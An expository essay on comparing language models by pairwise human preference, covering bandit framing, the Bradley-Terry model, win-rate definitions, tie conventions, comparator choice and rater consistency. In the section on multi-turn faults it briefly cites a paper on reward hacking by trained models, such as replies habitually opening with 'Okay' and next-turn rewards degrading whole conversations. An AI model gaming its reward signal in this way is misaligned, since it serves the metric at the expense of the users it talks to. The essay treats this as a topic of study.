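# Comparing language models by pairwise human preference: definitions, assumptions and statistics

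## Text generation as a bandit problem with human comparisons

Pairwise human preference is a way of comparing language models, which produce text in reply to a prompt. A human rater reads two answers to the same prompt and records which one they prefer. After many such choices, an evaluator can report how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. Developers also use this kind of choice to change a model through training, whereas evaluation only measures it.

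Much of the mathematics comes from the theory of bandit problems, a part of machine learning named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks one of several options and learns the reward for that option, but not what the others would have given. In a contextual bandit, they also get some information before each pick, as when a doctor sees a patient's symptoms before choosing a treatment. Text generation fits this description fairly well, except that we observe a human comparison instead of a reward.

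### One comparison in bandit terms

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, uses the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" to illustrate what users ask for. Suppose one model answers with five short lines (take a course, find a mentor and so on) and another with five paragraphs, each explaining why the idea might help. A rater reads both and picks the short list.

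The context, x, is the prompt together with any conversation before it. The action is a whole response, y or y'. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes an action as a complete string of tokens (words or pieces of words) up to some maximum length. The set of actions is therefore finite, which is convenient for theory, but it is very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

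The policy is the language model together with its sampling settings. For every context x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every response y. An evaluator who raises the temperature, the setting that makes sampling more random, is therefore testing a different policy, even though the underlying model is the same. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) defines a policy as a map from contexts to distributions over actions. This suits language models better than the definition in some bandit papers, where a policy always picks the same action in the same context, because language models usually sample.

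The feedback is the rater's label, 1 for y and 0 for y', and it covers only the two responses that the rater saw. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, describe the same limit in ordinary contextual bandits, where a website records whether a visitor clicked on the advertisements it showed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on others. They also distinguish policy evaluation, which estimates the average reward of a given policy, from policy optimisation, which looks for the policy with the highest average reward. Comparing two finished models is policy evaluation, although most of the literature on human preferences is about policy optimisation.

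### How the labels arise

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a compact description of how preference data come about. Their paper is about training. They treat it as an offline contextual bandit problem, "offline" meaning that the data already exist, and they seek a policy whose responses raters prefer and which stays close to a given reference model. An evaluator can drop that goal and keep the description of the data, which consists of N repetitions of four steps:

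1. Draw a context x from a context distribution ρ.
2. Draw two responses, y and y', independently from a behaviour policy μ(·|x).
3. Pick a human rater at random and ask which response they prefer.
4. Record 1 if the rater prefers y, and 0 otherwise.

Behind the label stands the preference probability,

p*(y ≻ y'|x) = E_h[ 1{h prefers y to y' given x} ],

where h is a rater and the average runs over the population of raters. In plain words, it is the share of that population who would pick y. The label is then a Bernoulli draw, a toss of a coin that lands on 1 with probability p*(y ≻ y'|x). If 70% of the population would choose the short list of career ideas, a randomly picked rater produces a 1 with probability 0.7.

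Under this definition, every rater may have a fixed preference, and the only randomness is in which rater answers. In other models, each rater's choice is itself random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a popular class of these, in which a person perceives the value of each option with some random error and picks whichever looks better. One label per pair of responses is not enough to distinguish a population in which 70% of raters always choose y from one in which every rater chooses y 70% of the time.

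In practice, the distribution ρ is a collection of prompts with a particular mix of tasks. In the prompt data behind InstructGPT, 45.6% of prompts asked the model to generate text, 12.4% were open questions and 3.5% were classification tasks. Comparing the same two models on a different mix might well give a different result.

Step 2 draws both responses from one policy, μ, which is fine for training data but amounts to comparing a model with itself. Swapping the names y and y' changes nothing about the procedure, so the average label is exactly one half, however good μ's answers are. Comparing two models requires a response from each. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, use a more general data model in which y comes from a policy μ and y' from a policy μ', which may or may not be the same. When the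 policies differ, the average label estimates how often raters prefer the first model's responses to the second's, which is called the expected preference or win rate.

Calandriello and colleagues also assume that p(y' ≻ y) = 1 − p(y ≻ y'). This fails if raters favour whichever response appears first and y always appears first, or if some raters call a tie and the evaluator scores it as a loss for both responses. Scoring each tie as one half restores the equation, though the label is then no longer binary.

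### Comparisons in place of rewards

In an ordinary bandit problem, the reward is a number on a common scale, such as advertising revenue, so one can average it for each policy and subtract one average from another. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* that there is no scale for objectively assessing the quality of a chatbot's reply.

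Some studies ask raters to mark each answer out of ten instead of comparing two, and Ji and colleagues examine what can go wrong. In a widely used model, the mark is the answer's true value plus the rater's bias towards that answer plus noise, so a large enough bias gives the worse answer the higher mark. Learning from comparisons has better theoretical guarantees than learning from marks when the marks are extremely biased, but this provable advantage disappears if comparisons are assumed to be just as biased and uncertain. The case for comparisons therefore depends on an empirical question, whether people are more reliable when they choose between two answers than when they grade one.

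Web search researchers worked on learning from comparisons well before chatbots. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) considers how a search engine could learn from its users' clicks. Raw clicks are poor scores because people tend to click on whatever is near the top of the page. But an engine can mix the results of two ranking methods into one list and see which method's results attract the clicks. This shows which method is better but not by how much. The paper calls this problem "dueling bandits", and in its search example, the probability that one method beats another is the fraction of users who prefer its results. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, studies the version with a fixed list of K options and gives the taste of food as another case where absolute scores are hard to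 obtain.

Both papers aim for low regret, which means finding a good option while showing users as few inferior ones as possible. An evaluator usually doesn't need to limit how often inferior options are shown, and can decide in advance how many comparisons to make for each pair.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) extended duels between actions to duels between policies. In each round, a context appears, the learner picks two actions, and a duel between them produces a winner. To compare two policies, one draws a context, takes the action each policy selects, and holds a duel between those actions. The average outcome over contexts measures how one policy does against the other. The paper codes a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so an average of 0.2 corresponds to winning 60% of the time. A published win rate between two chatbots measures the same thing, except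 that the coding differs and a language model samples its action.

In the same paper, Dudík and colleagues describe a drawback of relative feedback. With numerical rewards, the policy with the highest average beats every other policy, but with comparisons there may be no policy that beats all the others, even if every user has consistent tastes. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Dudík and colleagues therefore change the goal to finding a random mixture of policies that wins at least half the time against any other policy, and they show that such a mixture always exists. The mixture isn't needed when comparing only two models.

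With search engines, an evaluator compares the same few ranking methods repeatedly and can estimate each pair's probability directly. This does not carry over to text generation, because the same two long texts seldom recur word for word. The evaluator typically has one label, or a handful, for a given pair of responses and learns almost nothing about p* for that pair. With many labels, the evaluator can estimate an average over pairs.

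### The Bradley-Terry model

Nothing so far requires responses to have scores. Many methods add that requirement through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r(x, y) and sets

p(y ≻ y'|x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability p, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal. Equivalently, the odds p/(1 − p) equal e raised to the score difference, so adding score differences multiplies the odds.

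Under the model, the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C determine the probability that A beats C, even if nobody has compared A with C. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. The odds of A against C must be their product, 3.5, which is a probability of 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. If raters who compare A with C choose A only half the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three probabilities. The cycle among the three raters above is also impossible under the model.

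The choice of the logistic curve matters rather little. Yue and colleagues mention an alternative based on the normal distribution, which also gives 0.78 for the same two inputs. The assumption that one number per item is enough matters more.

Unanimous preferences are also a problem because, as Azar and colleagues point out, if raters always prefer y to y', the difference between the scores has to be infinite. A small sample can be unanimous by chance. If the true probability of preferring y is 0.8, three labels will all favour y about half the time.

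It also matters what the items are. In the formula above they are responses to one context, while a ranking of models gives one score to each model. The first version can hold exactly and the second still fail. Imagine two equally common kinds of prompt, and three models that each give one fixed response to each kind:

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of prompt | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
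| Second kind of prompt | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The Bradley-Terry formula holds for each kind of prompt but not for the averages. From averages of 0.60 and 0.70 it predicts 0.78, but the true figure is 0.85. This problem doesn't affect a comparison of two models, because the share of choices that went to A is a valid quantity even without underlying scores.

### Whole responses and single turns

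A language model writes token by token, but a whole response can still be treated as one action because its probability, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The drawback is that the rater's label applies to the entire text and doesn't record the reason for the choice. The label is 1 whether the rater picked the short list over the five paragraphs because of the length, one appealing idea, or a mistake in the fourth paragraph.

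Conversation is a bigger difficulty because each reply affects the context for the next one, whereas in a contextual bandit the contexts come from ρ regardless of the policy. An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking each model for a single reply to an existing conversation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes the same setup in training, where the model replies to a conversation history from a dataset and a reward model, a program that stands in for the rater, scores the reply. The earlier replies in such a history may be ones the tested model would not have written.

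In a live conversation, the context for the second response includes the first response and the user's reply. With the career prompt, one model might first ask what the user does for a living while the other lists five ideas. By the second turn, the first model's context includes the fact that the user is a nurse, while the second model's includes a complaint that its ideas were generic. Because the contexts now depend on the models, there is no common ρ, and p*(y ≻ y'|x) has no single x to refer to. Such a multi-turn comparison is no longer a bandit problem. An evaluator who stops after the first turn may find that raters prefer five ideas to a question, but will not see how the question helped later in the conversation.

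Some faults show up only over several turns. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the trained model's replies frequently began with "Okay". One such opening is harmless, so a judge of single replies has little reason to object to it. The paper also cites earlier findings that models trained on next-turn rewards improve the immediate turn but make the whole conversation worse. This evidence is about training, but comparisons of single replies also miss faults that develop across turns.

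One remedy is to have raters choose between two complete conversations that start from the same prompt. Each conversation is then a single action, so the bandit framing applies again. However, raters are then also judging the user's messages, so the result describes each model together with the real or simulated users who talked to it.

Work from 2026 models the sequence of decisions instead. *SeeUPO* (2026), a training method, models a conversation as a chain of contextual bandits with one virtual agent per turn, and updates the agents from the last turn to the first. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies by the average preference between the situations and actions that each policy reaches in the long run. This definition allows interactions of any length, but applying it to a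 chatbot would require preferences between replies to different contexts, which raters in an ordinary side-by-side comparison don't provide.

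## Defining expected preference between two policies

A rater's label applies to two particular texts, but an evaluator wants to compare the policies that generated them. Azar and colleagues therefore average over everything that varies between comparisons: the rater, the comparator's response, the context and the evaluated policy's response.

### The definition in three steps

The first step is the preference probability, p*(y ≻ y'|x), which already averages over raters. Next, keep y fixed and let the comparator, μ, write the other response. Averaging over what μ might write gives

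p*(y ≻ μ|x) = E_{y'∼μ(·|x)}[ p*(y ≻ y'|x) ],

the chance that y beats a random response from μ. Finally, draw the context from ρ and let the evaluated policy, π, write y:

p*_ρ(π ≻ μ) = E_{x∼ρ, y∼π(·|x)}[ p*(y ≻ μ|x) ].

Azar and colleagues call this the total preference of π to μ. It is the same quantity as the expected preference or win rate. Written as a sum, it is

p*_ρ(π ≻ μ) = Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y π(y|x) Σ_y' μ(y'|x) p*(y ≻ y'|x).

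In the training problem that Azar and colleagues study, μ is also the behaviour policy that produced the data. In an evaluation, μ can be any model the evaluator wants to compare with π. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition for any pair of policies, and counts π as preferred to μ if the expected preference is at least one half.

A result of 0.56 means that a random rater, shown a random prompt with one fresh response from each policy, picks π's response 56% of the time. It does not mean that π is better on 56% of prompts, or that 56% of raters like π better. The result would be 0.56 if raters split 56 to 44 over every pair of responses, and also if they all preferred π's response on 56% of prompts and the other policy's response on the rest.

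### A worked example

Take the career prompt again, and suppose that only two responses are possible, the short list (a) and the five paragraphs (b). As before, 70% of raters prefer the short list, so p*(a ≻ b) = 0.7. The comparator writes each response half the time, μ = (0.5, 0.5), while the evaluated policy favours the short list, π = (0.8, 0.2). When both policies write the same text, raters have nothing to choose between, and the preference probability is 0.5. Then

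p*(a ≻ μ) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60,

p*(b ≻ μ) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40,

p*(π ≻ μ) = 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56.

There is only one prompt, so there is nothing to average over contexts.

The result is much closer to one half than 0.7 is. Even a policy that always wrote the short list would score only 0.60, because the comparator also writes the short list half the time. An evaluator who discarded pairs with identical texts, which make up half of all comparisons here, would find that π's response wins 62% of the time. Long responses are rarely identical, but one-word answers and numbers often are, so an evaluator with many prompts that call for short answers like these should decide in advance how to handle identical pairs.

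### Three properties

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), a paper that treats preference learning as a game between policies, puts the definition for a single prompt in matrix form. Collect the preference probabilities in a matrix P, with a row for each response y and a column for each y'. In the example,

P = [0.5 0.7; 0.3 0.5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. If π and μ are columns of probabilities, the expected preference is πᵀPμ. The assumption that p*(y ≻ y'|x) and p*(y' ≻ y|x) sum to one becomes P + Pᵀ = 11ᵀ, a matrix filled with ones.

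It follows that the preference for π over μ and the preference for μ over π sum to 1. The second is μᵀPπ, which equals πᵀPᵀμ, so the sum is πᵀ(P + Pᵀ)μ. Every entry of P + Pᵀ is 1, so this is the total probability in π times the total probability in μ, which is 1. In the example, μ scores 0.44 against π. With many prompts, the same argument applies to each prompt and therefore to the average.

A comparison of a policy with itself must give one half, so an evaluator can easily test the whole procedure by comparing two batches of responses from the same model. If the result is 0.55 and the sample is too large for chance to explain it, something other than the model is affecting the labels, perhaps the order in which raters see the responses.

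The expected preference is also linear in each policy. Suppose a service sends each request to policy π₁ with probability λ and to π₂ otherwise. Its score against μ is

λ p*_ρ(π₁ ≻ μ) + (1 − λ) p*_ρ(π₂ ≻ μ).

The policy in the example is such a mixture, 80% "always the short list" and 20% "always the five paragraphs", so its score is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56. If μ or the prompt distribution is a mixture, the score is likewise the weighted average of the scores for its components. For example, if a model scores 0.70 on coding prompts and 0.50 on everything else, and coding makes up 30% of prompts, its overall score is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.56.

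### Ties

Where raters may call a tie, the usual definition adds half the probability of a tie:

p*(y ≻ y'|x) = P(rater prefers y) + ½ P(rater calls a tie).

All three properties still hold when a tie counts as half a win for each response. Munos and colleagues score ties this way in an example where each rater gives each response a numerical value and two values can be equal. *CoArena* (2026), a system for comparing agents that operate computers, does the same. Its raters can also choose "both unacceptable", which *CoArena* stores separately because it is a judgement about quality, but counts as a tie in the ratings. The win rate therefore does not distinguish two excellent responses from two useless ones.

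Another convention counts a tie as a win for neither side. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) uses it to compare AI research agents by their scores on a set of tasks. The choice makes little difference there, since only 4 of 168 pairs tie on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other. Human raters declare ties far more often. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that roughly 30–40% of votes were ties in each of three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models.

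At that rate the convention matters a lot. Suppose raters choose π in 45% of comparisons and μ in 20%, and call a tie in the remaining 35%:

| Treatment of ties | Score of π | Score of μ |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| A win for neither | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Left out | 0.69 | 0.31 |

A reader who sees only "45%" may well conclude that π lost. Under that convention, a model compared with itself would score 0.325 at the same tie rate, so equal models no longer score one half.

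If we leave out ties, one half still marks equality, but the result is the share of wins among decided comparisons, and prompts that often produce ties count for less. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the difficulty and subjectivity of the queries in 3,000 comparisons. Ties were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how likely a tie was. They also found that rating systems predicted outcomes better, by a relative 1–3%, when ties did not change the models' ratings.

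Tang and colleagues conclude that ties mostly reflect the query rather than equal ability between the models. That seems right, and it is a problem for inferring general ability, but less of a problem for estimating expected preference. If two models both correctly name the capital of France, one half is the correct value for that prompt, and if users often ask such questions, the overall score should be closer to one half. Reports should still give the share of ties next to the win rate, so that readers can convert between conventions for counting ties.

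### Why a win rate?

An evaluator could also reduce a language model's responses to a single number by averaging their scores from a reward model, or by measuring how much probability the language model gives to responses that raters liked. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that some form of win rate is the only sensible choice. They prove that no other evaluation is consistent with both what raters prefer and how often each prompt and response occurs.

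Preference-consistency, one of the theorem's two conditions, concerns the simplest comparison, with one prompt and one fixed response from each policy. It requires the score to be higher whenever the preference probability is higher. Average response length fails this condition because it does not depend on what raters prefer.

Prevalence-consistency requires prompts and responses to count in proportion to how often they occur. Formally, the score must be linear in the prompt distribution, in the evaluated policy and in the comparator, which Zhang and Ranganath call the anchor. Counting each distinct response once would violate this requirement. In the example above, the two responses score 0.60 and 0.40 against μ, so any policy that writes both would get 0.50, whether it writes the better one 80% of the time or 20%.

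Any score that meets both conditions has the form

E_{x∼ρ, y∼π(·|x), y'∼μ(·|x)}[ h(p*(y ≻ y'|x)) ]

for some strictly increasing function h. Zhang and Ranganath call this an h-win rate. The ordinary win rate is the case h(p) = p.

The proof uses the fact that any policy is a mixture of policies that always give the same response to a prompt, just as π was a mixture of "always a" and "always b". Because the score is linear, it must be a weighted average of scores u(x, y, y') for comparisons between one response y and one response y' to a single prompt x, with weights ρ(x)π(y|x)μ(y'|x). By preference-consistency, the values of u must have the same order as the preference probabilities p*(y ≻ y'|x), so u must be an increasing function of them. Calling that function h gives the formula above. Conversely, it is easy to check that every h-win rate meets both conditions.

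The theorem gives the same h for every prompt only if preference-consistency orders comparisons across prompts as well as within them. A preference probability of 0.7 must then count exactly as much on a question about film trivia as on a question about a drug dose. If the condition applied only within each prompt, each prompt could have its own h, and some prompts could count for much more than others.

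One objection to making evaluation linear in prompts is that some failures matter more than others. Suppose a model scores 0.56 on all prompts except one in a thousand, where it gives dangerous medical advice and every rater prefers the comparator. Its overall score is 0.999 × 0.56, or 0.559, which is too close to 0.56 for anyone to notice. Changing h makes little difference unless h gives enormous weight to probabilities near zero.

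Linearity is correct if the aim is to predict how often users will prefer one model's responses, because a rare prompt contributes few choices, however important it is. An evaluator who cares more about medical prompts can include more of them. The result is still a win rate, but for a different prompt distribution ρ from the one users generate. Reporting medical prompts separately is often better, since nobody then has to decide how much more a medical prompt should count than a question about film.

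Some reasonable aims conflict with linearity. Suppose one model scores 0.70 on coding and 0.50 on writing, and another scores 0.58 on both. With equal numbers of prompts in each category, the first has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.58. A developer who wants no group of users to get a bad product might judge models by their worst category and so choose the second. The worst-category score isn't linear in the prompt distribution, so the theorem excludes it.

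A drawback of linearity in the policy is that, against a fixed comparator, no mixture of responses can score higher than the best single response, so variety alone never raises the score. A model that tells the same excellent joke to everyone who asks for one gets the highest score, even though a user who asks twice would be disappointed.

Preference-consistency can also be challenged, because it makes rater preference the only thing that counts. If most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the confident answer must get the higher score. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem is therefore best read as a result about measuring preference. For someone who has already decided to measure preference and to weight prompts by frequency, the only remaining choice is the function h.

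### Transformed win rates

That choice is still a large one. Azar and colleagues use the same kind of transformation in training, where they write Ψ for h. Two cases matter most, the identity, which gives the ordinary win rate, and the logit,

logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)),

which turns a probability into the logarithm of the odds.

The logit is important because of its connection to rewards. It undoes the logistic function, so if the Bradley-Terry model holds for responses, then

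logit p*(y ≻ y'|x) = r(x, y) − r(x, y').

Averaging both sides over contexts and over the responses of both policies gives

mean logit = (average reward of π) − (average reward of μ).

The average reward of μ is the same whichever policy is compared with it. Average reward is therefore a logit win rate plus a constant, so both measures rank policies in the same order. Azar and colleagues use this argument to show what reward-based training optimises, and Zhang and Ranganath use it to show that their theorem covers average reward.

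Zhang and Ranganath also prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, every h leads to the same best policy. The response with the highest reward has the highest preference probability against any opponent, so a policy that always gives that response ranks first for every increasing h. But an evaluator usually compares two finished models, neither of which is the best possible policy, and the choice of h can then determine which one wins.

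A policy can have a higher average reward than another and still lose to it in more than half of comparisons, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. The first policy gives the response with reward 0 two-thirds of the time and the response with reward log 9 one-third of the time, so its average reward is (log 9)/3, about 0.73. The second policy always gives the response with reward log 2, so its average reward is lower, about 0.69. But that response beats the one with reward 0 with probability 2/3 and the one with reward log 9 with probability 2/11, so the second policy wins (2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(2/11) = 50/99 of comparisons, slightly more than half.

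The disagreement can be much larger. For example, against the same comparator, Model E could have a preference probability of 0.60 on every prompt, while Model F has 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.15 on the other half.

| | Mean probability | Mean logit |
|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Model F | 0.57 | 1.43 |

Raters choose E's responses more often, but F's mean logit is more than three times E's. Applying the logistic function to F's mean logit of 1.43 gives 0.81, which someone could easily mistake for an 81% win rate, though F's true win rate is 57%.

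This happens because the logit grows without limit as the probability approaches one. Azar and colleagues point out that a small increase near one then counts as much as a much larger increase near one half. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the logit, and so does going from 0.99 to about 0.993. If F's good half improved from 0.99 to 0.999, its win rate would rise by less than half a percentage point, but its mean logit would rise from 1.43 to 2.59. Azar and colleagues propose using the identity for training instead, partly because it is bounded.

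The identity is also preferable for evaluation because the ordinary win rate is easier to estimate than a mean logit. An average of labels estimates the win rate even with one label for each pair of responses, whereas the logit of a single label is plus or minus infinity. To estimate a mean logit, an evaluator needs many labels for each pair or a model that predicts the preference probabilities. If the evaluator uses a model, the estimate depends on that model being right.

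Evaluators sometimes transform the win rate without meaning to. When several people judge the same comparison, *CoArena* counts it once, using their consensus. Suppose the consensus is the majority vote of three independent raters. A response with preference probability p wins that vote with probability 3p² − 2p³, which strictly increases with p and is therefore another possible h. On this measure model E scores 0.65 and model F 0.53, so the gap grows from 3 points to about 12. Majority votes may be a good way to reduce noise, but their average isn't an estimate of the ordinary win rate.

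### The comparator is part of the result

An expected preference is always relative to a particular comparator, so "Model A has a win rate of 70%" is incomplete unless the comparator is named. The choice of comparator can change the order of the models as well as the size of the numbers. Suppose A scores 0.70 against C and B scores 0.60, while against D, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.65. An evaluator who uses C would correctly rank A first, and an evaluator who uses D would correctly rank B first.

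Nothing strange has to happen for this to come about. Let half the prompts be about coding and half about writing:

| | A against C | B against C | A against D | B against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Writing | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

A is better at coding and B is better at writing with either comparator. But C writes so badly that both models nearly always beat it, so B's win rate on writing prompts is only 0.09 higher than A's. Against D, a good writer, the difference is 0.50. Up to rounding, the figures fit the Bradley-Terry model within each kind of prompt. Under that model, raters comparing A and B directly would choose A about 79% of the time on coding prompts but less than 10% of the time on writing prompts, or roughly 43% overall.

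Because expected preference is linear in the comparator, a policy's score against a mixture of C and D is the weighted average of its scores against each. With equal shares, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.625. A scores higher than B only if C supplies more than 60% of the opposing responses. The same problem arises when an evaluator averages a model's win rates over all its competitors, as *Ground, Iterate, Trace* does, because the list of competitors then acts as the comparator. Adding a few models similar to C would help A relative to B.

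Munos and colleagues provide a real example, with an automated judge in place of human raters. They trained several summarisation models from the same supervised model and compared every pair. Against the starting model, a version trained with an ordinary reward model scored 0.990 and a version trained with their own method scored 0.982. Against a third version, trained by playing against itself, the order reversed, with scores of 0.511 and 0.592. The 0.008 gap against the starting model could be noise, but even if those two scores were really equal, comparing against the starting model alone would have missed the 8-point difference against the third version. In a direct comparison of the first two versions, the judge preferred the second 59.8% of the time.

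Using a single comparator is still standard practice, since comparing every pair requires many more comparisons as the number of models grows. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of comparator matters. They had automated judges compare every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark. Then they used each model in turn as the only comparator and checked how well the resulting ranking agreed with the ranking from all pairs.

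They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, τ was 0.957 when the comparator was Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the ranking, and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest of the 22. If the rankings have no ties, about 5 of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order with Gemma and about 21 with o3. Agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking was lower throughout, and was again lowest with o3, at 0.324 compared with 0.581 for the best comparator.

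Very strong and very weak comparators both did badly, because a comparator that always wins or always loses cannot separate the models it faces. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so comparing against o3 on those prompts did not show which of the others was better. The judges in this experiment were programs, and human raters might have produced different figures, but the explanation applies to any judge.

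Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a middling comparator for leaderboards, and no common comparator for sets of three models or fewer, where comparing every pair is practical. That is good advice for ranking. But when a company wants to know whether a new model should replace its current one, the current model is the right comparator, even if one of the two wins nearly every time.

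## What is assumed about the raters

A win rate requires fairly few assumptions about the raters, mainly that they are a random sample of the people whose preferences the evaluator wants to know. If they are, the average of their labels will estimate the expected preference even if they disagree with each other, change their minds or choose for poor reasons.

To see why, write p_h(y ≻ y'|x) for the probability that rater h picks y when shown both responses. This is 0 or 1 for a rater with a firm preference and somewhere in between for a rater who wavers. The preference probability is the average over raters,

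p*(y ≻ y'|x) = E_h[ p_h(y ≻ y'|x) ],

which is the same as Azar and colleagues' definition when every p_h is 0 or 1. A randomly drawn rater's label is still 1 with exactly this probability, even if p_h differs wildly between raters, or if one rater's choices on different pairs don't fit together.

The condition about the population is strict, and whether it holds depends on how the evaluator recruits raters. The raters must also choose in the study as they would outside it. Suppose 70% of attentive readers prefer the short list of career ideas, but a fifth of the paid raters click at random to finish sooner. The average label is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66, which is correct for the paid raters but too low for attentive readers. Random clicking pulls every win rate towards one half without changing which model is ahead. Careless raters who always pick the longer response can also change which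 model is ahead.

Methods that give each response a single score, such as the Bradley-Terry model, further assume that each rater is transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They also assume that all raters share one scale, so that the same score difference applies to everyone. Even if each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own, a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent the mixture, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. The reason is the same as in the earlier example with two kinds of prompt, where the formula held for each kind but failed for the averages.

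### Disagreement between raters and inconsistency within a rater

As noted earlier, one label per pair cannot distinguish raters who all pick the short list 70% of the time from a population in which 70% always pick it and 30% never do. Comparing the labels of two different raters doesn't help either, because they agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time in both populations. Asking the same rater twice does help:

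| Population | Preference probability | Agreement between two raters | Agreement of a rater with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater picks the list 70% of the time | 0.7 | 58% | 58% |
| 70% always pick the list, 30% never do | 0.7 | 58% | 100% |

There is a general formula behind the table. If a rater's two answers are independent, the rater repeats the same choice with probability p_h² + (1 − p_h)². Averaging this over raters and subtracting the agreement between different raters gives

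self-agreement − agreement between raters = 2 Var_h(p_h).

The variance is zero when all raters are equally likely to choose a given response. It is 0.21 when 70% of raters always choose one response and 30% always choose the other, which accounts for the gap of 42 percentage points. Shirali and colleagues use the same idea in training. They prove that the usual kinds of estimator cannot use anonymous labels to recover how much raters differ, but that pairs of labels from the same person make this possible. The formula assumes that raters don't remember their first answer. Those who do will tend to repeat it and look more consistent than they are.

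Evaluators rarely collect repeated labels. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), a study of the consistency of automated judges, reports that existing benchmarks have no data on how consistent their human raters are.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Its participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged a total of 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of the pairs (68%). They repeated their choice in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better".

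If we ignore ties, raters who picked their usual favourite 80% of the time would be consistent 68% of the time. But participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer counted as inconsistent, so outright reversals may have been less common. The sample is also tiny, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Because each person judged their own questions, we cannot measure agreement between raters to compare with the 68%, and we cannot apply the formula above.

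Raters can also disagree with each other even when each is consistent over time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters was modest, but when they saw a pair again much later, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Staying within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale, and people may judge similarity more consistently than preference.

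*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when their choice is swapped. Fifty raters chose the better of two responses and then explained their choice. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps, and some praised the rejected text. One rater had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then called the other answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, "specific and accurate". However, raters saw only one text on the explanation page. The 91% of swaps they missed isn't a rate of inconsistency, because someone who has forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they picked might well pick the same one again.

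Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't reflect a real preference. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question at different times often gave unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth using. They are concerned about answers from people who have no preference, and answers that depend on things like wording or the order of the responses.

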